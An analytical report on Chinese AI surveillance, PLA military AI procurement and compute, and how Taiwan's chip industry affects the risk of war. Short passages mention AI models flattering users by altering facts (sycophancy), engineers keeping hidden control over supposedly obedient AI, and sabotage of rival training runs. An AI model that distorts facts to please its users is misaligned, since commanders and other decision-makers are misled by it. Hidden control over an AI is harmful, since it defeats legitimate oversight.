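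In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, crowds in many cities protested against Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. Cameras and censors had not prevented the protests. Police then used phone-location data to find people who had been near them, and searched phones in the street for foreign apps. Surveillance helped police find protesters afterwards much more than it helped them predict what protesters would do. The demonstrations soon stopped, but the government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, so it is impossible to say how much surveillance helped to end the protests.

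### Sales abroad

China is the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to an article on the ASPI report quoted in Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025). Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies and found that winning a politically motivated police contract roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export. In a separate 2023 paper, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

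In Uganda, for example, the government used Huawei's facial recognition to pursue opponents after protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The equipment made it easier to arrest opponents, though Ugandan leaders didn't need China to give them the idea. Chinese police also build direct ties with foreign police forces, which research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as a neglected part of China's security policy.

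Most of these customers want something affordable that works, and Chinese companies can supply it without the best models. China's commercial lead in surveillance could therefore grow even if it stayed behind in frontier AI. But the buyers' governments still need competent police to act on what the cameras detect.

### Whether one-party rule could become permanent

Today's systems make protest riskier and probably rarer, but they fall far short of making a government permanent. Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring fell, which is evidence that AI can replace some staff, but the Xinjiang platform created so much work that one official complained of colleagues' tired, red eyes. U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *China's Policing At Home and Abroad* (2026) describes a police reform in which China is still building up local forces as well as buying technology.

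Dictatorships also change from the top. Caplan pointed out that the Soviet Union and China both became less totalitarian when leaders with different ideas succeeded Stalin and Mao. Surveillance of the public does nothing to prevent this. Surveillance can help a leader watch rivals, but it also gives power to whoever runs it. In 2015 a Chinese court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, the party's former security chief, to life in prison for corruption and leaking state secrets, and many observers believe Xi saw him as a threat.

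Aschenbrenner's version would overcome these obstacles if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and security chiefs, and obeyed one person completely. Nobody has built such systems. With them, an authoritarian government could be very hard to remove, and a successor might inherit them. A leader would still have to trust that the AI was obedient and that the engineers who trained it had not given themselves a way to control it.

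This is also where an international lead could matter most, because foreign competition puts pressure on governments that run their countries badly, and a China well ahead in AI would face less of it. If the security workforce in places such as Xinjiang shrank with no loosening of control, that would be a sign that the party was replacing people with AI. Enforcing the new ethnic unity law, which includes rules about what parents tell their children, will show how far AI can take over that work.

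## What an AI lead would add to China's military power

The Communist Party can watch its own citizens without better AI than the United States has, but in war an army's AI has to outdo its opponent's. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, measures itself against the American military, which it calls the "strong enemy". Chinese military writers hope that AI will help the PLA see, decide and act faster than the Americans, and perhaps predict what they will do.

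### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese writers describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gives armies modern machines, and informatisation links units and sensors through networks. In the third stage, "intelligentized" warfare, AI analyses what the sensors collect and takes over part of the planning and fighting. The PLA is working on the second and third stages at the same time, although the third depends on data that the second must supply.

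*浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, argues that AI is changing how armies win and can strengthen every stage of an operation. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the army's engineering university, went into more detail in the journal China Military Science. According to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Zhu wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, display the battlefield in real time, let algorithms draw up the best plans and automate some decisions.

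The Pentagon's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, identifies "multi-domain precision warfare" as the PLA's core operational concept. The PLA would connect its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, then use AI to find weak points in how American forces work together, which it would strike. Disabling a command centre and a few communications satellites, for example, might do more harm than sinking several ships. Pentagon analysts think China expects the full integration of AI to bring the next revolution in warfare, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*.

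The Pentagon has a reason to stress Chinese strengths because doing so helps it justify its budget, but its report also describes Chinese weaknesses at length. The report came out in December 2025, and most of its information dates from 2024.

### From raw data to a commander's decision

The most ambitious use of AI in this kind of war is anticipation. Suppose that American tanker aircraft start moving to Guam, a carrier leaves Japan early and its sailors stop posting on social media. A Chinese system might combine these clues with satellite pictures and stolen messages, and conclude that the United States is preparing to defend Taiwan. It could then simulate several responses and recommend one before the American forces were in place. China is much further along with some of these steps than with others:

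| Step | State of the Chinese effort |
|---|---|
| Collect data | In service |
| Combine it into one picture | Partly in service, with AI versions on trial |
| Forecast the opponent's moves | Units are asking companies for tools |
| Simulate responses | Wargames in regular use, AI additions in development |
| Advise the commander | Units are asking for prototypes |
| Act before the opponent can | An aspiration |

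China already has surveillance and hacking capabilities that did not require a frontier AI model. The Pentagon counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of reconnaissance at the end of 2024, including 67 launched that year. (The same Pentagon report gives a total of just over 359 for January 2024, so the two figures probably use different definitions.) Chinese radars can probably detect ships and aircraft well beyond the chain of islands that runs from Japan towards the Malay Peninsula, and Chinese hackers have broken into American telecommunications companies.

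AI matters more once the data arrives, because information about a moving target quickly goes out of date. An aircraft carrier can travel about 30 nautical miles in an hour. If a satellite photographs one and analysts need an hour to find it in the picture, it could by then be anywhere within 30 nautical miles. If software finds it within ten minutes, it can't have gone more than 5:

After an hour: π × 30² ≈ 2,800 square nautical miles to search

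After ten minutes: π × 5² ≈ 79 square nautical miles to search

Cutting the delay to a sixth reduces the search area to a thirty-sixth. The PLA is interested in gains like this. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes many notices in which PLA units asked companies for software to combine images, radar, sonar and other signals. Some units also wanted to map normal shipping traffic to help software detect anything unusual. Combining these signals is difficult because sensors produce data in different formats and sometimes contradict each other. Warships can also stop broadcasting their position.

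Forecasting is harder still. AI can predict where a ship will be in ten minutes, and it may learn how American exercises usually unfold. But it has hardly any past cases from which to learn whether a president would send carriers to defend Taiwan, and false alarms would be a problem here, as they are in predicting protests. PLA units have asked for forecasting tools anyway. One notice requested "trend prediction for certain types of events", and others proposed using news, social media and business data to predict political tensions. An opponent who knew about such a system could try to mislead it, for instance by moving tankers to Guam every month until the software treated this as normal.

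The PLA already tests its plans in wargames against "blue forces" trained to imitate the American military. The Department of War is almost certain that the PLA is adding AI to these wargames. No computer can simulate every possibility. If each side has 10 options at every turn, five turns each produce ten billion possible sequences. AI can narrow these down by learning which options are worth examining, as Go-playing programs do. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a simulated war over Taiwan depends on guesses about how well missiles work and how long people will resist. The software may produce a plan that works only because one of those guesses is wrong.

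China's nuclear early-warning satellites can reportedly detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Forecasting an enemy's intentions would be harder, because they leave no trace like the intense heat of a launch, and a commander would need time to decide whether to believe the forecast.

PLA officers would still have to act on the AI's output. The Pentagon found that the PLA would struggle to coordinate strikes between its services and to check quickly what it had hit (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). Better AI might help with the checking, but it can't make services cooperate if they have rarely done so under pressure.

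The United States is also working on all of this. InternetUA reports that American forces used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, and DefenseScoop (2025) describes commercial AI tools that give Pentagon staff live information from the social network X. China would gain an advantage from anticipation only if it were faster than an opponent that has already used AI in war.

### Drones, target recognition and cyber operations

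At its military parade in September 2025, China displayed underwater, ground and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft that can fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In July 2026 Xi called for the armed forces to use more AI and autonomous technology. China has many kinds of drone in service, but a parade can't show how well they would fight together. When the PLA held a large exercise around Taiwan in December 2025, Erickson singled out the PLA's long-range rocket artillery and did not mention AI.

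The PLA's drone swarms seem to be at the trial stage. In one notice, it asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. An operator could hardly steer 80 drones individually, and an enemy would try to jam the signals. The drones therefore need enough AI to divide up tasks and keep going when they lose contact. This software has to run on small chips inside the drones, so having the largest data centres wouldn't help much in combat, though it could help train the software.

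AI for recognising targets is closer to regular use. The Department of War reports that the PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites. Most of the targeting notices in CSET's collection were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few were about assessing damage. The collection also included many requests for AI to pick out submarines from sonar recordings, along with projects to map the temperature, salinity and background noise of the sea. American submarines are among the greatest threats to a Chinese invasion fleet, so finding them this way would matter a great deal, but there is no public evidence that the PLA has managed it.

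Chinese hackers were already effective before they had much help from AI. The Volt Typhoon campaign infiltrated critical American infrastructure, and the Pentagon thinks China could disrupt a gas pipeline, for example, for days or weeks. AI could let the same number of hackers attack more networks and fix failed attacks faster. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Commercial progress could reach the PLA especially quickly in hacking, because its units can download open-weight models such as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which did so well in the British hacking tests.

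The PLA also wants AI for what it calls the cognitive domain, meaning people's beliefs and decisions. One notice requested a system that could swap faces in videos and draw on a library of fake material in at least ten languages. Existing tools can easily make convincing fakes, but it is much less clear that the fakes would weaken Taiwan's will to fight.

### Evidence from purchasing records

Much of the public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from purchasing notices. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the notices, then read many of them themselves. Most projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests units were trying out prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

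CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI contracts from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. There were about three times as many requests, but the PLA can publish several notices for one purchase, so more than a third of the planned purchases may have gone through.

More recent notices name commercial models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. In November 2026 two US House committees published more examples, including a January 2026 request for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The committees did not identify a live operation in which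 the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

The committees also reported that people connected with a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the AI company Zhipu. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not know what the visitors had discussed.

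WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it benefits when such purchases cause alarm. More than 540 of the records named a particular chip. Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, appeared in 177, and the H100 in 58. The controls caused shortages and failed tenders, but buyers adapted by using shell companies, renting computing time, or buying approved Chinese brands of server that contained American chips.

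A notice is good evidence that a unit wanted something enough to ask for it where American analysts could read the request, but poor evidence of what the PLA can do. The notices could make the PLA look stronger than it is, because the winning company may have failed to deliver, or the product may have worked in a trial and never reached a combat unit. They could also make it look weaker, because they leave out classified projects, which may include the most advanced ones.

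CSET's researchers also did not count the notices in their collection by purpose, so we can't tell what share concerned forecasting or advice to commanders. They included some doubtful cases, such as space projects whose "algorithms" might be ordinary orbit calculations. The notices are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite them individually, so its quotations are hard to check.

Not every chip purchase involves AI, either. One cyber unit required its A100-class servers to run hashcat, a program that guesses passwords quickly. Hashcat uses the same chips as AI but doesn't need a language model.

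### Obstacles inside the PLA

Some of the strongest doubts come from Chinese experts. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found that they worried about poor data, weak testing and whether commanders would trust AI. Without realistic data, developers can't test a system properly, and without proper testing, commanders have little reason to trust it.

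False reporting within the PLA may make its AI less useful. In March 2024 General He Weidong, then one of its most senior officers, complained that the leadership was receiving false reports and that troops were being given poor equipment. If officers claim that broken equipment works, software that learns from their reports will produce plans that assume it does.

AI models can also give officers the answers they want. In June 2026 PLA Daily called models' tendency to alter facts to suit a user's biases a "severe threat", according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Political censorship could make this problem worse. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, warns that intelligence analysts may become less objective if they use models that conform to party ideology. For example, a model that describes Taiwanese people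 as longing for unification would be a bad guide to how hard they would fight.

Xi has meanwhile removed many of the people who might correct such mistakes. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the PLA's top commanders. That left only one of the six officers Xi appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and that officer's career was in enforcing discipline. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that Xi hopes machines can make up for commanders he doesn't trust. Probasco and colleagues similarly think that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it lacks confidence in its officers.

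Lim also searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for key phrases. Articles insisting that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the newspaper's coverage of AI also grew sharply, so their share of that coverage rose only from about 5% to 6%. As Lim points out, an official newspaper can show what the PLA has committed itself to, but not what individual officers believe.

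Software won't easily replace experienced commanders. Officers have to recognise when its advice is foolish, and those who have seen colleagues disappear may hesitate to overrule a system the leadership favours. Officers may also ignore good advice, because following it and failing would look worse than keeping to the usual practice.

The PLA also hasn't fought a war in decades, so it has little combat data of its own and can't know which of its systems would survive jamming, deception and panic. It is trying to learn from other countries' wars. In some notices it requested software for translating Ukrainian, and the Pentagon reports that it has studied how Russia and Ukraine use drones. But changing official doctrine takes time. The PLA issued one generation of its main operating manuals in 1999 and began the next only in 2020, and its own leaders have complained that they can't update the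 manuals as they learn.

The Pentagon thinks the purges probably disrupt the PLA in the short term but could make it more capable later if they reduce corruption. Erickson agrees, and stresses how much progress China made in missiles and surveillance during the investigations. But the Pentagon reached this judgement before the removals of January 2026, which may have done more harm because Zhang and Liu had much more operational experience than the people left above them.

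### Whether a commercial lead would reach the armed forces

A country can have excellent AI companies and an army that uses them poorly. China's large state-owned arms manufacturers have struggled with AI, so the PLA has been buying more from civilian companies. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers in one CSET dataset were not traditional military contractors, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. These nontraditional suppliers won more contracts than the traditional ones, but their contracts were smaller on average. Many procurement notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies.

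Open-weight models avoid some of these difficulties. The PLA can run DeepSeek on a closed military network without having to send secrets to the company or sign a contract with it. But the US military can download the same model. If a Chinese open-weight model became the best in the world, any military advantage would depend on which country's forces used it better. A secret or closed Chinese model could give the PLA a more exclusive advantage, especially in hacking, where a few months might be enough to find and use flaws that nobody else knew about.

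The PLA also benefits from American commercial AI. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. The PLA therefore doesn't have to wait for China to take the lead to use advanced AI, and a Chinese lead might add less to its military power than people expect.

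Fitting a model to military work is the slower part. Engineers have to connect it to secret databases, test it with real users and persuade officers to change their routines. If that takes two years, starting with a model three months behind the best one hardly matters. Probasco and colleagues similarly argue that better American models don't guarantee that the American military will be better at using them.

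### How much compute military AI needs

The PLA's purchasing records show that it wants American chips, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that it doesn't need them and "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul and Bresnick cite hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion.

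In response to such findings, an Nvidia spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That comparison is fair for training a frontier model but not for running a smaller one. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s, so the laboratory had requested more than enough chips to run it.

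Many military tasks need very little compute. Suppose the PLA wanted to search 20 million square kilometres of the western Pacific for ships every hour, using pictures in which each pixel covers a square metre. That comes to 2 × 10¹³ pixels. A typical image-recognition program might do 400,000 operations per pixel, and an H100 at 30% of its top speed does about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour:

2 × 10¹³ pixels × 4 × 10⁵ operations ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

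8 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 4 H100s

Four chips could do it, though the PLA doesn't have enough satellites to take all those pictures. Export controls can't prevent this kind of use.

Simulating a war with language models would take much more compute. Suppose a commander wants 10,000 simulations, each with 100 AI agents playing officers and politicians, and each agent processes 100,000 tokens, for a total of 100 billion. With a model like DeepSeek's V3, 145 H100s could finish in a day. A commander with less time to decide would need more chips. Finishing within an hour would take about 3,500, and in practice several times as many, because models write more slowly than they read.

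Even the biggest contract in WireScreen's study was small relative to China's total computing power. It was for a cluster of 474 servers for the National University of Defense Technology, priced at about $55 million. If each server held eight AI chips, the cluster would have just under 3,800. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, so the government could find that many chips for the PLA if it wanted to.

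Supporters of the controls have a better argument when it comes to training models. McFaul and Bresnick point out that China's best models come from commercial companies, many of which trained them on American chips, and that the PLA uses those models. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* also argues that American-designed chips matter to the PLA's plans. If a chip shortage slows DeepSeek, the PLA gets a worse model. But Chinese models trail American ones by only months, so the controls have probably delayed the PLA by only months as well. They would matter more if the shortage widened that gap, or if forecasting and simulation turned out to need the best models.

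### China's declared position

The Chinese government says people should remain in control of AI weapons. In a paper for a United Nations conference in December 2021, it urged countries to keep weapons under human control and not to use military AI to seek absolute advantage. China has also affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 is broader, covering all major military operations.

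These commitments leave China a lot of room. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can switch off once they have started, and hardly any army would want to build one. In 2024 China declined to endorse more detailed principles that about 60 countries had agreed to at a conference in Seoul. None of its commitments comes with inspections, and "human involvement" could mean anything from an officer who studies the evidence to one who has ten seconds to press a button.

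Keeping a person in charge also makes it harder to act faster than the enemy. If the software takes a second to recommend a strike and the commander takes ten minutes to check it, faster software saves almost no time. The PLA would then be under pressure to let commanders approve whole categories of action in advance, and it could still claim that a human had decided. Probasco and colleagues worry that relying too much on such software could lead to miscalculation. They want Washington to discuss this risk with Beijing, although they don't expect binding agreements.

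### Signs of a real advantage

Purchasing records would be more convincing if they showed the PLA moving from trials to regular use. Large repeat orders for the same decision-support system from several regional commands, or contracts to train thousands of people to use it, would suggest that officers had found it useful. If the purchasing notices of 2027 and 2028 are still mostly for small projects with deadlines of a few months, the PLA is probably still experimenting.

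The US Navy can test more directly whether China anticipates its movements. It could track how quickly Chinese ships and aircraft respond when an American ship changes course without warning, and whether they sometimes arrive before there is any visible reason to. A steady improvement over several years would be hard to attribute to wider satellite coverage alone if the number of satellites had stayed about the same. Chinese patrols that repeatedly turned up near American submarines would be even more worrying, but the Navy would almost certainly keep that secret.

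Unscripted PLA exercises could also provide evidence. The most useful result would be that commanders with the AI system do better than commanders without it, even when the blue force jams communications and plants false signals. The PLA may already run such comparisons, but it has little reason to publish the results.

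## Three views of how Taiwan's chip industry affects the risk of war

The PLA prepares above all for a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI companies use. Some analysts think the chip industry protects the island, because an attack would cut off supplies that China and many other countries need. Others think the industry gives China a growing reason to attack. A third group expects Beijing to decide on political grounds and doubts that chips will make much difference.

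### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison gave a name to the idea that chips deter an attack in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). He argued that the United States would very probably defend Taiwan because so many American companies relied on its factories for computers, network equipment and chips. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought the United States and its allies had fought mainly to protect Kuwait's oil supply. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because although oil may have brought Kuwait help, it didn't stop Iraq from invading and was one of the things Iraq wanted.

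Over the next decade, Taiwanese companies moved much of their laptop and phone production to China. Addison then revised the theory, as he describes in *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield* (2022). In a 2009 documentary, he argued that China would hold back because an attack would do it so much harm.

The silicon shield therefore has two parts, and one can fail while the other still works. First, China itself depends on Taiwan's chip industry, so an attack would hurt China whatever other countries did. Second, the rest of the world also depends on that industry, which makes the United States and its allies more likely to fight for the island or punish China.

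China used to depend very heavily on Taiwan for chips. Around 2022, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”*, Chinese companies could make only about 6% of the chips China's electronics industry needed, and TSMC made 70% of the rest. Domino Theory, an online magazine that covers Taiwan, later put the island's share of China's chip imports at about 36%, which is lower but still substantial.

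AI has raised the world's stake in Taiwan's chip industry. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, cites a 2021 industry estimate that a year without Taiwan's chip factories would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. Replacing the factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. The losses would be much larger now, since Nvidia's data-centre business alone brings in more than $100 billion a quarter. American companies also need Taiwan for more than chips. Sherry Hsiao notes in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, that Nvidia's Rubin platform relies on 150 partners there.

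Taiwan's leaders have used the idea cautiously. In an essay reprinted in *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy* (Office of the President, 2021), Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called the chip industry a "silicon shield" that helped Taiwan protect itself and others from authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains. This is a vaguer claim than saying that it would prevent an invasion. Taipei Times (2022) reported that, at about the same time, one of her ministries played down the theory and said only that Taiwan had "an important position in the global supply chain".

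Taiwan's present government is trying to keep the world dependent on its chips. President Lai Ching-te said in October 2026 that other countries would rely on them more as demand for AI grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026). A year earlier, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested that Taiwan move half of its chipmaking capacity to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier said her negotiators would not agree, Asia Times reported. When TSMC pledged another $100 billion for its American operations in July 2026, the cabinet promised to work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)). *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a strategy that also includes swarms of drones.

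*Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) makes the best defence of the shield. Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, points out that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded, because the likely losses looked greater than the gains. For about 25 of those years, the likely losses have included Taiwan's chips. On this argument, chips can help prevent a war without being the main reason for peace, as long as they add enough to the likely losses to matter when the decision is close.

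This makes the shield hard to test. American military power, the difficulty of landing an army on the island and China's trade with the rest of the world would also explain why there has been no war. Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups in 1996, when China was firing missiles near Taiwan, and Addison took this as a sign that the United States would protect the island's exports. But American companies needed Taiwan far less in 1996 than they do today, so Washington may have had other reasons to send the carriers. A columnist in Taipei Times (2025) similarly argues that the United States has tried to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 and that the silicon shield is a myth.

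Chips might still strengthen America's existing commitment to Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) predicts that cooperation on AI hardware will deepen American interest in Taiwan's security. Domino Theory counts at least 41 notices to Congress of new arms sales to Taiwan between 2017, when TSMC began talks about an American factory, and 2024, compared with 27 in the previous ten years. Chips may have contributed to the increase, but China's armed forces were also growing quickly in those years, which would be reason enough to sell Taiwan more weapons.

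### How export controls weaken the shield

American export controls reduce one part of the shield, China's own dependence on Taiwan's chips. A war would cut China off from the advanced ones, but that threat deters China less if Washington has already cut off its supply. McKinney argues that each new control leaves China with less to lose from a war. Soon after the first broad controls, an opinion article in Taipei Times (2022) warned that cutting China off completely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading".

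For AI chips, China is now close to that point. Some Chinese designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, when new American rules took effect. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC then halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still order chips made with TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Those processes are good enough for chips in cars and household appliances but not for competitive AI chips.

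Taiwan's government may go further. In June 2026 it was considering limits on AI chip sales to all customers in mainland China as part of trade talks with Washington, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable with restricting such an important industry. The limits would make China less dependent on Taiwan in exchange for closer ties between Taiwan and the United States. This makes sense for Taiwan only if American support deters Beijing more than the prospect of losing Taiwan's chips does.

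Much of China's AI compute consists of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or rent abroad. TSMC makes those chips too, so an attack on Taiwan would still stop China from getting new ones by any route.

If the controls fail and China learns to make good chips, it will no longer need Taiwan's. But McKinney thinks the controls could also be dangerous if they succeed, because a China that can't catch up on its own might decide it has to take Taiwan's chip industry by force. This overlaps with the view that Taiwan's chips make an attack more likely. Chih-Yuan Lu, a Taiwanese chip executive whom Addison interviewed for his documentary, compared the industry to a piece of jade in the pocket of someone who can't fight off robbers.

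### The argument that Taiwan is becoming a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, give this view its most developed form. Aidan Powers-Riggs works at CSIS and Sam Bresnick at CSET. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to stay ahead in AI, and nearly all of these chips come from Taiwan.
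2. Export controls keep most such chips from China, so a halt in production would hurt the United States more.
3. Chinese leaders may come to believe that the United States is close to a breakthrough that would give it a decisive economic and military advantage.
4. They may also conclude that China can't catch up in time by its present methods.
5. Stopping Taiwan's production would slow American AI enough for China to catch up or move ahead.
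6. This opportunity will shrink as TSMC builds fabs elsewhere, although the United States is unlikely to become very independent of Taiwan before 2030.
7. Beijing therefore has a reason to attack sooner than it otherwise would.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that politics will still matter most to Beijing, and that its leaders may well think talk of AGI is overblown. They also list reasons for China to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about whether the PLA is ready. But they worry that AI could add to existing pressures at a bad time, with a Communist Party congress in late 2027 and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

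A made-up example shows how AI could tip the decision even if politics mattered more. Suppose Chinese leaders value taking Taiwan at 60 and put the expected cost of a war at 100, so they don't attack. They put the harm from a decisive American lead at 150 and think an attack would halve the chance of one. The benefit of attacking then depends on how likely they think the American breakthrough is:

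10% likely: 60 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 150) = 67.5

60% likely: 60 + (0.6 × 0.5 × 150) = 105

In the second case, the benefit exceeds the cost of 100, although AI accounts for less than half of the benefit. But the AI part is a product of three numbers, so it falls to zero if leaders expect no breakthrough or think an attack wouldn't delay one. It would also make little difference if the expected cost of war were 300.

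### Seizing the fabs, denying them and acting in time

Some people who call Taiwan's chips a target think China would want to seize the fabs and run them. In June 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling said that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The remark drew a lot of attention because Chen had worked in the State Council's research office, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders agreed.

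Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are mainly concerned that China could want to deny the United States access to Taiwan's chips, even if China never made any there itself. Destroying the fabs would achieve this, so their likely destruction would not discourage an attack made for that purpose.

Building fabs in America gives Beijing another reason to attack Taiwan soon. Once TSMC could supply American companies from Arizona, the United States would be much safer from denial, because an attack on Taiwan would no longer cut those companies off from chips. Until then, Beijing might feel it had to act while it could. It would feel less of this pressure if it wanted to run Taiwan's fabs itself, because they would still be worth having after TSMC had built others.

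### Preventive war and sabotage

This is the logic of preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be in a worse position later. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a country strikes first because it believes an enemy is about to attack. Preventive wars are hard to avoid by negotiation, because the side that will be stronger can't easily make a believable promise not to use its advantage. An American president could assure Beijing that the United States would never use superintelligence against China, but the next president might ignore the promise.

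China's prospects matter as much as America's. If Beijing expects to have its own EUV machines and plenty of memory by the early 2030s, it can wait. The motive to attack is strongest if the export controls work and China's efforts to get round them fail. This is awkward for supporters of the controls, including Bresnick, who has also argued for limiting China's access to American compute.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention a related idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that any country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might begin by spying, then covertly hack the project to spoil a training run, and as a last resort bomb data centres. The threat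 is to stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

An attack on Taiwan would also be a way to stop a rival's AI, but a very clumsy one. Sabotage could start small, and the other side could end it by giving up the project, whereas a war over Taiwan would be a severe escalation from the start. A war would also leave every AI chip already in American data centres running, while hacking could interrupt the model that worried Beijing. If Chinese leaders took the threat of American superintelligence seriously, they would probably try hacking and tighter limits on rare earth exports before going to war. This is a serious gap in the target argument, although these less drastic methods might fail.

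### Politics before chips

Hsiao believes AI has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The Communist Party considered unification essential to China's "great rejuvenation" long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to it. David Sacks argued much the same in 2023 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (He is a Taiwan specialist at the Council, not the investor of the same name who became President Trump's AI adviser.) Sacks thought China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage.

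Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, told the New York Times in 2023 that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. Liu had a commercial reason to reassure customers, but several Taiwanese scholars told Domino Theory the same thing.

The think tank Defense Priorities cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a year of severe fighting with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35%. It argues that a government prepared to accept that would hardly change its mind over chips. It also argues that if the loss of Taiwan's chips could deter China, China would probably wait until it no longer needed them. The first argument is weaker than the second, because even a fairly small additional loss can matter to an undecided government.

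Some people point out that China wanted Taiwan before the island had a chip industry. McKinney similarly replies that the wish for unification explains why China might attack at all, but not why it would choose 2028 over 2038, and that chips are more likely to affect the timing.

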